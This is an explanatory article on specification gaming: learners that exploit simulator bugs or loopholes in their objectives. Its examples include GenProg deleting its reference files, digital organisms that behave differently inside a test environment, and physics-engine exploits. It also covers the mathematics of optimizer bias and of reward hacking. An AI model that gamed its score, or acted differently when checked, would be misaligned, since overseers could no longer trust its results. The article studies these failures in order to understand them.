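$$x_i \le x_{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n-1.$$

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs to check, so it passes. A complete test would also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input. The people who wrote these tests were thinking of human programmers, who take that requirement for granted.

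GenProg's tests ran real code on a real computer, so the empty list can't be blamed on a faulty simulator. This makes it a very clear example of an objective loophole.

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in files. After several generations, many programs that were clearly still broken suddenly got perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files. With nothing to compare against, the fitness function gave full marks to that program and to all its peers, which had done nothing unusual. The researchers' idea of a good score was reasonable, but the code that computed it was faulty. This still counts as an objective loophole, because the objective is the number the learner is actually made to increase, even if the researchers intended a different one.

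### The thick lens

Whether Gagné and colleagues' lens, the one over 20 metres thick, is a simulator exploit or an objective loophole depends on whether a perfect simulator has to include the absorption of light by glass. If each centimetre of glass let through 99.8% of the light, 20 metres would let through about 2%. If the score depended on a bright image and the simulator treated glass as perfectly clear, the design is a simulator exploit, because the lens would have scored lower in a perfect simulator. If the score depended only on how sharply the lenses focus light, the design is an objective loophole, because the lens could keep its score in a perfect simulator.

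An engineer could remove the lens by adding the missing physics to the simulator or by penalising thickness in the objective. The second is much easier and is probably what most people would do. But this means the label partly reflects which repair we choose.

### Carbon atoms at a single point

In the carbon case, two groups argued about this. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, similar to a buckyball, which is a hollow cage of 60 carbon atoms. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements that had low energy according to the model, and it put all the atoms in the same place.

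According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked, "Why did your genetic algorithm violate the laws of physics?" The programmers asked why the physics model hadn't caught that case. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another low-energy arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

It is easy to see how a well-tested model could fail like this. In its simplest form, such a model adds up an energy for every pair of atoms,

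$$E = \sum_{i<j} V(r_{ij}),$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between atoms $i$ and $j$. Sixty atoms make 1,770 pairs. If $V$ is mistakenly low at a distance of zero, piling up all the atoms collects that mistake 1,770 times. Physicists would normally test a model on arrangements that atoms might actually take, where the mistake never shows.

The programmers have the stronger argument. Real carbon atoms can't share a point, so a correct model would have given the pile a very high energy and a very poor score, which makes this a simulator exploit. If the arrangement had been possible, the physicists might well have welcomed it. However, the energy model was both the simulator and the objective, so the same faulty code made both wrong. Lehman and colleagues classify the case under misspecified fitness functions, as they do the lens, although they also say that it revealed edge cases in the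 simulator.

### Organisms that stopped copying themselves

Charles Ofria's experiment had both kinds of fault, one after the other. He worked with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. Organisms that performed certain tasks ran faster and so made copies faster. To isolate how organisms become robust to harmful mutations, Ofria needed to stop them from getting faster. So he made the system pause at every mutation, measure the mutant in a separate test environment, and delete it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

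Copying rates stayed constant for a while, as expected, but then started to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They looked harmless in the test but copied quickly everywhere else.

The digital organisms' behaviour can be read as a simulator exploit, even though the organisms don't model anything outside the computer. The test environment stood in for the normal one, just as a simulator stands in for reality, and it was inaccurate in one respect.

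Ofria then ran a real version of the perfect-simulator test by giving the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. This helped, but copying rates kept rising because some organisms now performed the useful tasks only part of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster in the normal environment. The remaining problem was an objective loophole, because the rule judged each mutant on one trial, which can't reliably identify an organism that is fast half the time. Ofria eventually tracked copying rates down each line of descent and, as the experiment ran, removed any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

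### What the designers would have said

Nobody can run the perfect-simulator test exactly, but its result at least depends on how the world works. The acceptance test relies on people's judgement, and it can give opposite results for two very similar behaviours.

Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms lost points for stepping off the trail and couldn't sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to go one step too far. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping at the end. Lehman and colleagues list this among valid solutions and call it elegant. But a fixed count only works on a trail of that length, just as Ellefsen's alternating networks only work if food and poison alternate. The same collection lists those networks as a failure.

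Both behaviours use a regularity in the environment to succeed without the sensing that seemed necessary. They differ in what the researchers wanted. Ellefsen's group was studying how networks learn and remember, and alternating bypassed that question. Grabowski's group wanted organisms that could follow the trail, and counting was an interesting way to do it. If they had wanted organisms that could follow trails of any length, the step counter would have been a loophole.

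Other definitions also rely on intent. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. This is close to an objective loophole, but it also covers many simulator exploits. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a public list of such cases, calls this a "somewhat vague category" and says it refers to clear hacks rather than merely poor solutions.

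Asking the designers in advance wouldn't remove the vagueness. Sims presumably had no opinion about creatures that rock themselves forward until he saw one. Cully's team thought walking with no foot touching the ground was impossible until a simulated robot did it on its elbows. So the acceptance test comes after people have seen the behaviour work. But a team with a deadline may then be tempted to decide that whatever training produced is what it wanted all along. Writing down beforehand what the behaviour is for would at least make that harder.

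It can also be unclear who the designers are. In the carbon project, one group built the search and a different group wanted the result.

### "Cheating" and "creative"

On his web page for the video *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (1994), Sims describes some outtakes as "unexpected methods of cheating", and Lehman and colleagues call Krčah's somersault a cheat. The word is harmless as a joke but misleading if taken literally, because someone who cheats normally knows a rule and breaks it. Krakovna and colleagues compare specification gaming to a student who copies another student's homework, but that student knows what the teacher wanted. Sims's creatures could sense the angles of their joints, contact with other surfaces and, for some tasks, the direction of a light. Nothing in the creatures or the search corresponded to "you are supposed to walk".

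The same process of varying designs, measuring them and keeping the fastest produced the falling towers and later the crawlers. Dharna and colleagues make this point about reinforcement learning, where the same optimisation produces both breakthroughs and exploits. So in these cases "cheating" describes a mismatch between the score and what the designer wanted, and the learner has access only to the score.

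Ofria's organisms are a harder case. Lehman and colleagues describe them as "playing dead", which suggests an intention to deceive, and there is no evidence of one. But unlike a falling tower, the organisms did behave differently in the test and outside it. Anyone could confirm this by changing the inputs, whatever they expected to see. Part of what the phrase describes is therefore the organisms' behaviour, not the observer's interpretation.

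Whether a behaviour is "creative", in the sense of original and effective, depends less on the observer than whether it is "surprising". Researchers can measure whether a gait is effective once someone has chosen a goal, and its originality depends on what people had already invented. Neither changes when the researchers get used to the gait. Lehman and colleagues argue that it would be parochial to refuse to call evolution creative if a human who invented the same thing would be called creative. People who think creativity requires intention will disagree, and experiments with block creatures will not settle that disagreement.

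Whether a behaviour counts as effective depends on the goal, though. GenProg's empty list is effective only if the goal is to pass the tests. People who praise a loophole as creative are usually judging it by its score instead of by the designers' goal, without noticing that they have switched.

### How the two collections sort their cases

Lehman and colleagues sort their anecdotes into four categories. Dharna and colleagues use five, which they describe as "somewhat overlapping". Roughly, they line up like this:

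| | Lehman and colleagues | Dharna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective loophole | Misspecified fitness functions | Gaming the training signal |
| Simulator exploit | Unintended debugging | Breaking the intended constraints of the environment |
| Valid discovery | Exceeding the experimenters' expectations | Superhuman performance; scientific discovery |
| No counterpart | Convergence with biology | Failures in foundation models |

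The two entries in the bottom row use different criteria. "Convergence with biology" covers results that resemble something in nature, whether or not anyone wanted them. Foundation models, large models trained on vast amounts of internet data, are a kind of system, and Dharna and colleagues argue that the older kinds of failure occur in them too.

The other rows match only loosely. "Unintended debugging" includes bugs in software that doesn't simulate anything. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class in Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student's evolved neural network won many games by requesting a move extremely far away. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. The bug, the tournament and the wins were all real, so a perfect simulator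 would have changed nothing. By the tests above, this is an objective loophole, or even a valid discovery if the organisers were happy to count crashes as fair defeats.

Thompson's evolved circuit, which Lehman and colleagues include among the valid solutions, is also a doubtful case because it worked only on one particular chip at the temperature of one laboratory. It is a discovery for someone who wants to know what evolution can do with silicon, but a manufacturer who needed ten thousand working chips would have rejected it.

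## Why optimisation seeks out a simulator's errors

Physicists had tested their model of carbon atoms well, but William Punch's evolutionary search still found a flaw in it. Such a search can find flaws without being designed to, because a candidate whose score rises through a simulator error survives just as it would after a real improvement.

### Ten million tries

Suppose that one candidate in a million is an exploit that owes its high score to a bug. A designer who tries 20 candidates at random will meet an exploit with probability

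$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{20} \approx 0.00002,$$

or 0.002%. The true figure is probably lower, since designers don't choose at random and tend to avoid strange designs. A program that makes ten million random trials should find about ten exploits. The chance that it misses them all is roughly $e^{-10}$, or 1 in 22,000. So a simulator can serve engineers well for years and then fail in a single training run.

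Evolution and reinforcement learning build on whatever has scored well so far, so they find an exploit more easily when a path of rising scores leads to it. Suppose an exploit needs six correct settings, and a random guess gets each one right one time in ten. Guessing all six at once works one time in a million. But if each correct setting raises the score by itself, a search can work on one setting at a time and keep whatever helps, which takes about ten guesses per setting, or 60 in total.

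A guided search can also do worse than a random one. If the exploit adds nothing to the score until all six settings are right, the search gets no reward for coming close, and it may spend all its trials improving an ordinary gait that uses other settings. A bug that gives a small push for a small overlap between two bodies is therefore easier to find than an equally rare bug that needs an exact position. This makes the number of exploits in a simulator a poor predictor of how often training will run into one.

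### Why the best score is too good

Choosing the highest score misleads people even if the simulator has no bugs in the usual sense, only small errors that average out to zero. Let $v_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and let its simulated score be

$$\hat v_i = v_i + e_i,$$

where the error $e_i$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Now suppose that all the candidates are equally good. Only the errors can then decide which one wins, so the winner is simply the luckiest. A single candidate has a 2.3% chance of an error above 2, but the best-looking of 100 has a 90% chance, because only one of the hundred has to be that lucky. The winner's average error is

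$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i e_i\right] = \int x\; n\,F(x)^{n-1} f(x)\,dx,$$

where $n$ is the number of candidates, $f$ is the bell curve and $F(x)$ is the chance that a single error falls below $x$. This comes to about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If a thousand gaits all truly reach 0.30 metres per second and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 0.02, the best-looking gait will appear to reach about 0.365.

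*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper studies decision analysis, in which people estimate the value of several options and take the one with the highest estimate. They should expect disappointment on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Machine learning has the same problem. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) begins from the fact that when several models are compared on the same test data, the one with the best score looks better than it is.

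The winner's error grows slowly with the number of candidates. Even with a million, it averages only about 4.9 standard deviations, so small errors of this kind do limited damage however long the search runs. Bugs, however, don't follow a bell curve. The mistake that let carbon atoms pile up at one point may have been thousands of times larger than the model's usual errors, and once a search finds such a mistake, it will keep it.

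When errors follow a bell curve, equally good candidates are the worst case, because a candidate much better than the others will usually win because of its quality rather than its error. The calculation also assumes that each candidate's error is independent. In an evolutionary search, a gait and a slightly altered copy of it have almost the same error, so Cully and colleagues' 40 million trials gave fewer than 40 million independent chances of a favourable error.

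Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a simple example in which shared errors remove the bias that comes from choosing the option with the highest estimate. Two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the chooser takes that option. If both estimates always err in the same direction, the chance falls to 50%, and the chosen estimate is correct on average. Similarly, if the simulated floor has slightly too much grip and every gait gains exactly 0.02 metres per second, all the speeds are wrong but the fastest gait still ranks first.

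### Simulation optimization bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, work out the same bias for policies trained in simulation. Nobody knows the exact masses, friction and delays of a real robot, so they treat these parameters, which they write together as $\xi$, as random. Let $J(\theta,\xi)$ be the expected score of the policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$ in a simulator with parameters $\xi$. The designer wants the policy with the highest average over everything $\xi$ might be:

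$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right].$$

A computer can't run infinitely many simulators, so it draws $n$ of them at random and maximises the sample average

$$\hat J_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n J(\theta,\xi_i).$$

For a policy fixed in advance, this average is unbiased, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\hat J_n(\theta)] = J(\theta)$. It can become biased when the learner chooses the policy after the draw. Deriving this bias takes three steps.

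1. In any one draw, the highest score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy $\theta$, so $\max_{\theta'} \hat J_n(\theta') \ge \hat J_n(\theta)$.
2. Averaging both sides over all possible draws gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\theta'} \hat J_n(\theta')] \ge J(\theta)$.
3. This holds for every $\theta$, including the truly best one, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_{\theta'} \hat J_n(\theta')] \ge \max_\theta J(\theta)$.

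The expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectation. The difference between them is the *simulation optimization bias*:

$$b_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\theta} \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta J(\theta) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The optimisation bias is the expected amount by which the best score found in simulation exceeds the best score truly attainable. It is zero only if the best policy also scores highest in practically every random draw of simulators. Otherwise the learner can raise its simulated score by adapting to the particular simulators it happened to get.

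### A catapult on Mars or Venus

Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a passenger in a catapult that is about to fire straight up. The catapult is on either Mars or Venus, with a 70% chance of Venus. The passenger doesn't know which and can only choose the extension of the spring, $\theta$, with the aim of flying as low as possible. By conservation of energy, the height of the flight is

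$$h = \frac{k(\theta - x)^2}{2mg},$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is the planet's gravity, $k$ is the stiffness of its spring, and $x$ is the extension at which the catapult doesn't fire at all. That extension is 0.5 metres on Mars and 1.5 metres on Venus. With Muratore and colleagues' values for the other parameters, the best compromise is about 1.25 metres, which gives an average flight of 30.1 metres.

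Now suppose the passenger prepares by simulating one planet, drawn at random. The best setting is 0.5 if the planet is Mars and 1.5 if it is Venus, and in both cases the simulated height is zero. The simulation therefore always predicts a flight of 0 metres, but the best average height any setting can achieve is 30.1 metres.

With two draws, there is a 42% chance that the sample contains both planets. The passenger then has to compromise, and the simulated average is 37.5 metres. Otherwise it is still zero. These results average 15.8 metres over many repetitions, so the bias falls to 14.4 metres. With 30 draws, Muratore and colleagues give a bias of about 0.91 metres.

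The bias shrinks because one policy has to suit more simulators at once. Take $n+1$ simulators and form $n+1$ smaller groups, each leaving out a different one. The average score over all the simulators equals the average over these groups. If every group could have its own best policy, the scores could only go up or stay the same:

$$\max_\theta \hat J_{n+1}(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1} \max_\theta \hat J_n^{(-i)}(\theta),$$

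where $(-i)$ marks the group without simulator $i$. Each group is itself a random draw of $n$ simulators, so taking expectations gives $b_{n+1} \le b_n$. Muratore and colleagues built a rule for when to stop training on this idea.

### What was promised and what was possible

The passenger who simulated only one planet has a further problem. A setting of 0.5 or 1.5 is a poor choice for someone who may be on the other planet, and the true average flight with these settings is 63.8 metres. The simulation promised 0 metres, and a better choice would have given 30.1. Write $\theta_n$ for the policy that looks best in the draw. Its expected disappointment has two parts:

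$$\mathbb{E}\left[\hat J_n(\theta_n) - J(\theta_n)\right] = b_n + \left(\max_\theta J(\theta) - \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta_n)\right]\right).$$

The bias $b_n$ is the difference between the promise and the best possible result, here 30.1 metres. The term in brackets is the loss from choosing the wrong policy, here another 33.7 metres. This loss is real because a better policy existed and the learner did not choose it.

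The amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the best true value, which corresponds to $b_n$, is easy to confuse with the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its own estimate. Smith and Winkler's (2007) *Correction to* the 2006 paper replaced one set of results because of an error in their simulation model. The example has three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The original figures match the first quantity, and the corrected figures measure the second.

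| Separation $\Delta$ | Original figure | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

At a separation of 1, the disappointment is more than twice the original figure. A small simulation optimization bias therefore doesn't guarantee that the chosen policy will perform as well as it scored.

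Smith and Winkler recommend mixing each estimate with a prior expectation. Suppose that true values follow a bell curve around a mean $m$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and that the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. The corrected estimate is then

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v_i - m).$$

If true values vary as much as the errors do, half of a candidate's apparent advantage is probably luck. Reducing the estimate to account for this removes the bias if the assumed probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim questions where those probabilities would come from. For a simulator, they would have to account for the size and frequency of bugs that nobody has found.

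### A flaw in every simulator

Drawing more simulators doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Write the score in one simulator as

$$J(\theta,\xi) = J_{\text{real}}(\theta) + c(\theta) + e(\theta,\xi),$$

where $e$ varies from simulator to simulator and averages to zero, while $c$ is the same in all of them. Averaging over more simulators shrinks the effect of $e$ and leaves $c$ untouched. The learner maximises the sum, so it can still raise its score by finding policies with a large $c$.

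The catapult formula, for example, leaves out air resistance. Venus has a very dense atmosphere, so a real flight there would be lower than the formula predicts. Even if the passenger drew a million planets and got a bias of practically zero, the predicted height would still be wrong.

The shared error $c$ causes trouble when some policies gain more from it than others, but not when it is the same for every policy, like the floor with slightly too much grip. Hasselmann and colleagues' simulated swarm robots slid past one another instead of getting stuck. This helped controllers that crowded robots together more than it helped others, and varying the mass of the robots would not have revealed it.

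Muratore and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes the real system is among those the random draw could produce, which nobody can guarantee. A small simulation optimization bias shows that the policy isn't fitted too closely to the particular simulators drawn, but it doesn't show that those simulators resemble the real world.

### The simulation lemma

One way to deal with shared errors is to limit their size. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that if a simulator is accurate enough at every step, it also gives nearly the right score to every policy, a result known as the *simulation lemma*.

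They consider a system with $N$ possible states, in which transition probabilities determine where each action leads. The simulator $\hat M$ has the same states as the real system $M$, but its rewards and transition probabilities may be slightly off. If each of these numbers is within $\alpha$ of the true one, where

$$\alpha = O\left(\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{N\,T\,G}\right)^2\right),$$

then for every policy $\pi$ and every starting state $i$,

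$$\left|V^\pi_M(i) - V^\pi_{\hat M}(i)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $V$ is the expected total discounted reward, $T$ is the number of steps before discounting makes the rest negligible, $G$ is the most reward a policy could collect in that time, and $O$ means "up to a constant factor". To halve the error in the scores, the simulator's individual numbers have to be four times as accurate.

If every policy's simulated score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true score, the policy with the highest simulated score has a true score at most $2\varepsilon$ below the best policy's. In the worst case, the simulator scores the best policy $\varepsilon$ too low and the chosen one $\varepsilon$ too high. The guarantee is strong because it covers every policy, including those that nobody has thought of but an optimiser will find.

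The condition is just as strong. The simulator has to be accurate for every action in every state, whereas developers mostly check it on movements that people expect a robot to make. The reason this matters is visible in a modern form of the lemma, which Jamieson teaches in a course on reinforcement learning at the University of Washington:

$$Q^\pi - \hat Q^\pi = \gamma\,(I - \gamma \hat P^\pi)^{-1}(P - \hat P)\,V^\pi.$$

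The left side is the error in the policy's score for each state and first action. On the right, $P$ and $\hat P$ hold the true and simulated transition probabilities, so $(P-\hat P)V^\pi$ is the simulator's one-step error in the expected value of the next state. The inverse matrix adds up these errors over the states that the policy reaches in simulation, giving later ones less weight, so errors in states it never reaches don't contribute. A simulator can therefore be accurate for a hand-designed gait but very inaccurate for a learned one that spends its time in a part of the simulation that nobody has checked.

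Kearns and Singh's own learning algorithm builds its model from trials on the real system and treats a state as known only after trying every action there many times. In the model, any move into an unknown state leads to a state with no reward and no exit, so a plan can't score well by relying on something untested. If the algorithm can't find a good enough plan among the known states, it visits unknown ones to collect data. The guarantee requires many visits to each state. The number grows with the fourth power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error, so halving the error takes 16 times as many visits.

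### When two policies swap places

The simulation lemma concerns the size of errors in the scores, but a learner only needs to know which policies are better than others. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a paper from the University of Edinburgh and Stanford University, defines exploitation in terms of this ranking. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the score of policy $\pi$ in a world with transition probabilities $\mathcal T$, and let $\mathcal T'$ be a simulator of that world. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies for which

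$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi).$$

In words, $\pi$ is better in reality and $\pi'$ is better in simulation. The studies of robot swarms called this a rank inversion.

This definition of model exploitation follows the one that Joar Skalse and colleagues gave for *reward hacking* in 2022. They keep the world fixed and compare two reward functions, the one the designers want and the one they wrote down. The two functions are *hackable* if one policy scores better than another on the first function but worse on the second. Model exploitation is thus formally related to the simulator exploit, and reward hacking to the objective loophole.

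The main theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all slight variations of its action probabilities. For such policies, any two sets of transition probabilities are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. A simulator that differs from reality will hardly ever produce exactly the same ranking, so in practice almost every imperfect simulator is exploitable.

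The proof is geometric. At any policy, each of the two scores has a direction in which it rises fastest. If these directions differ, moving in some third direction raises one score and lowers the other. A tiny step forwards and a tiny step backwards along that third direction give two policies, one of which scores higher in the simulator and the other in the real world.

The remaining possibility is that the directions agree everywhere in the set. The score is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the directions agree throughout even a small region, they agree everywhere. The two rankings are then identical, a case the theorem excludes.

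Reversed pairs can occur even among policies that a learner might choose. The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within a small margin of the best score, or only those that nearly always take the same action in the same situation.

### How exploitation and reward hacking differ

For any exploitable simulator, one can construct a reward function that produces the same reversal in the real world. It gives positive reward for the actions that $\pi'$ takes more often than $\pi$ in each state, and negative reward for those it takes less often. However, some hackable reward functions have no equivalent simulator error. For example, if designers want a machine to press the left of two buttons but the reward function rewards pressing the right one, the reward is hackable. No error in the simulator could cause the same problem, because what happens after a press doesn't affect the score.

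Skalse and colleagues also reported an encouraging result. If the designers choose from a finite list of policies, then under mild conditions there is always a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one but never puts a worse policy above a better one. It can treat two policies as equal when one is really better. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition to this result and shows that the result has no general counterpart for simulators.

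The paper's counterexample has three policies: one always takes the rewarded action, one never does, and one does so in only one of two states. The guarantee fails here only because every possible simulator ranks the three correctly, which also makes exploitation impossible. Nobody yet has a general test for which finite lists of policies are safe.

### The safe horizon

An exact reversal can be too small to matter, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. A simulator is *$\varepsilon$-exploitable* if, for some pair of policies, reality prefers one by more than $\varepsilon$ and the simulator prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. This can be ruled out if the learner doesn't look too far ahead. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, which is 10 steps for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$. With rewards between 0 and 1 per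 step, no $\varepsilon$-exploitation is possible as long as

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

$H$ is the *safe horizon*. $\delta$ is the simulator's worst one-step error, meaning the largest difference between the real and simulated probability of any set of next states, after any action in any state. A rougher but more memorable rule is that the horizon should stay below $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$.

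With a tolerance of 1 point, the safe horizon is 11 steps when $\delta = 0.01$ and 101 steps when $\delta = 0.0001$. So looking about ten times as far ahead requires a simulator a hundred times as accurate. This is partly because the tolerance stays at 1 point while the highest possible score grows with the horizon. If the tolerance is instead a fixed percentage of the highest possible score, ten times the horizon requires roughly ten times the accuracy.

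The formula is hard to apply to an ordinary physics engine. Suppose the engine computes one exact next position for a robot's foot, and the real foot always lands a millimetre away. The engine assigns probability 1 to something that never happens, so $\delta$ is 1 and the safe horizon is just $1+\varepsilon$ steps, even if the millimetre is harmless. The theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions, whereas positions and speeds vary continuously. The paper leaves the continuous case to future work.

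The formula is also very cautious, as the paper's small examples show. With a horizon of 10 steps, one simulator with a $\delta$ of 0.81 had a largest reversal of 0.66 points, although the theorem allowed 8.79. Another with a $\delta$ of 0.64 was closer to reality by this measure but had a much larger reversal, 4.35 points. A third, with a $\delta$ of 0.14, produced no reversal among the policies compared. Artificial worst cases reach the limit exactly, so nobody can tighten the general formula, but it is little help in judging how exploitable a particular simulator is.

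### Exploitable and exploited

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a learner will find it or that finding it would do much harm. The paper notes that small, rare reversals are unlikely to be a meaningful safety concern.

Training in an exploitable simulator can still improve real performance. Suppose that a policy has one adjustable number, $x$, its real score is $-x^2$, and its simulated score is $-(x-1)^2$. The simulator is exploitable because $x=1$ scores better than $x=0$ in simulation but worse in reality. Training that starts at $x=-10$ and climbs to the best simulated score ends on the wrong policy, $x=1$, but still raises the real score from $-100$ to $-1$.

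During most of that climb, the simulator and reality agreed on which way was up. More generally, let the simulated score be the real score plus an error, $J_{\text{sim}} = J_{\text{real}} + c$. A small step in the direction in which the simulated score rises fastest changes the real score in proportion to

$$\nabla J_{\text{real}} \cdot \nabla J_{\text{sim}} = \|\nabla J_{\text{real}}\|^2 + \nabla J_{\text{real}} \cdot \nabla c.$$

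A small step in the direction that raises the simulated score fastest also raises the real score whenever the real score has a steeper slope than the error. The directions of fastest increase for the two scores only have to be less than 90 degrees apart, and at 10 degrees the learner still gets 98% of the possible real improvement from each small step. By the theorem, even the slightest difference in direction means that a reversed pair exists, so a simulator can be exploitable everywhere and still be good for training.

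A simulator's errors tend to cause trouble later in training. As a policy approaches the best real behaviour, the real score levels off, and most of the remaining gain in simulation comes from the error. Further training then raises the simulated score and lowers the real one. This would explain why stopping early might help, as Hasselmann and colleagues suggested for their swarms. A large bug can dominate training much sooner if the simulated score rises steeply from ordinary behaviour towards it.

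The restriction to nearly optimal policies needs similar care. If every policy on the list is within 1 point of the best *real* score, choosing the wrong one loses at most 1 point, however many pairs the simulator reverses. The loss has no such limit if the policies are instead within 1 point of the best *simulated* score, and designers normally have only simulated scores.

So whether an exploitable simulator does harm depends on how large its errors are, whether they favour some policies over others, and whether training for higher scores leads the policy towards them. None of the theorems settles this for a particular robot. A team can get some evidence by saving the policy at several points during training and testing each version on the real machine. If the simulated scores keep rising while the real ones fall, the learner has probably begun to exploit the simulator's errors.

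## How physics engines are exploited

Physics engines take shortcuts that can cause errors. Real motion is continuous, but an engine calculates it in separate steps, checks for overlapping bodies at each step, and stores the results in numbers of limited size. These shortcuts do little harm in ordinary movements, but evolutionary searches have exploited all three.

### Free energy from the time step

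An engine needs a rule for what happens to a body during one step. The simplest rule, the explicit Euler method, assumes that the body's velocity and the force on it stay constant until the next step. A weight on a frictionless spring shows where this goes wrong. Let $x$ be the weight's distance from its resting position, $v$ its velocity, $h$ the length of a step and $\omega$ the frequency of the spring in radians per second. One step is then

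$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\,\omega^2 x_n.$$

The energy per kilogram is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$, and on a real frictionless spring it never changes. If we put the new position and velocity into this formula, the terms containing $xv$ cancel, which leaves

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + \omega^2 h^2\right) E_n.$$

So the simulated spring gains energy at every step, and a fast spring gains far more than a slow one. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a spring at 10 radians per second (about 1.6 swings a second) grows by a factor of 1.01 per step, or about 2.7 over one second. At 50 radians per second, the factor is 1.25 per step, or about five billion over one second. Even with steps a tenth as long, the fast spring's energy would grow about 12-fold in one second.

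Karl Sims, whose block creatures fell over instead of walking, first used this method when he evolved swimmers. Lehman and colleagues recount that it worked well for typical motion, but some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts. Halving a cube's width cuts its mass to an eighth and its resistance to turning to a thirty-second, so it would swing 5.7 times as fast on the same twisting spring. That alone would make the slow spring above swing faster than the fast one. The formula doesn't give the size of Sims's error, because his swimmers also had motors and water resistance, but it does explain why quick movements would gain so much more than slow ones.

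Many engines improve on this with little extra computation by calculating the new velocity first, then using it to update the position. The energy of the spring then rises and falls a little but doesn't keep growing, as long as $\omega h$ stays below 2. Above 2, the energy again grows without bound, and a search that can keep making parts lighter and faster may still push $\omega h$ that high.

Sims (1994) warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* that bugs in a simulation "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". This is fair for errors in energy conservation, because even a slightly faster twitch makes a creature swim slightly faster, but "inevitably" is too strong for simulation bugs in general.

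### Bodies that overlap

A simulated foot can be above the ground at one step and below it at the next. The engine notices the overlap only then, and has to push the two bodies apart. If it removes an overlap of depth $d$ within a single step of length $h$, the foot leaves at a speed of

$$v = \frac{d}{h}.$$

A physics engine that removes a 2-centimetre overlap between two objects in one 4-millisecond step pushes them apart at 5 metres per second, enough to throw an object more than a metre into the air.

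Sims's creatures exploited an error in the collision code when he tried to evolve jumping. If a creature struck the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the code threw the whole creature upwards. Sims fixed this and the swimming error, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that didn't break the laws of physics.

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator chose the length of the time step separately for each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution produced robots with only a few cells, which therefore got long steps. Their lowest cells sank into the ground before the engine detected any contact, and the engine then pushed them back up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

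A longer time step can let a cell gain much more energy this way. Suppose the simulated ground pushes back like a spring of stiffness $k$. A cell that suddenly appears at depth $d$ gains up to $\tfrac{1}{2}kd^2$ of energy that it did not supply. At the same falling speed, a time step ten times as long allows ten times the depth and a hundred times the energy gain.

Sims's creatures could only use errors that were already in the simulation, whereas Cheney's robots could make the simulation less accurate by changing their own bodies. Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot and adjusted the calculation of the time step. Using one short time step for every robot would have prevented the problem but slowed the simulation.

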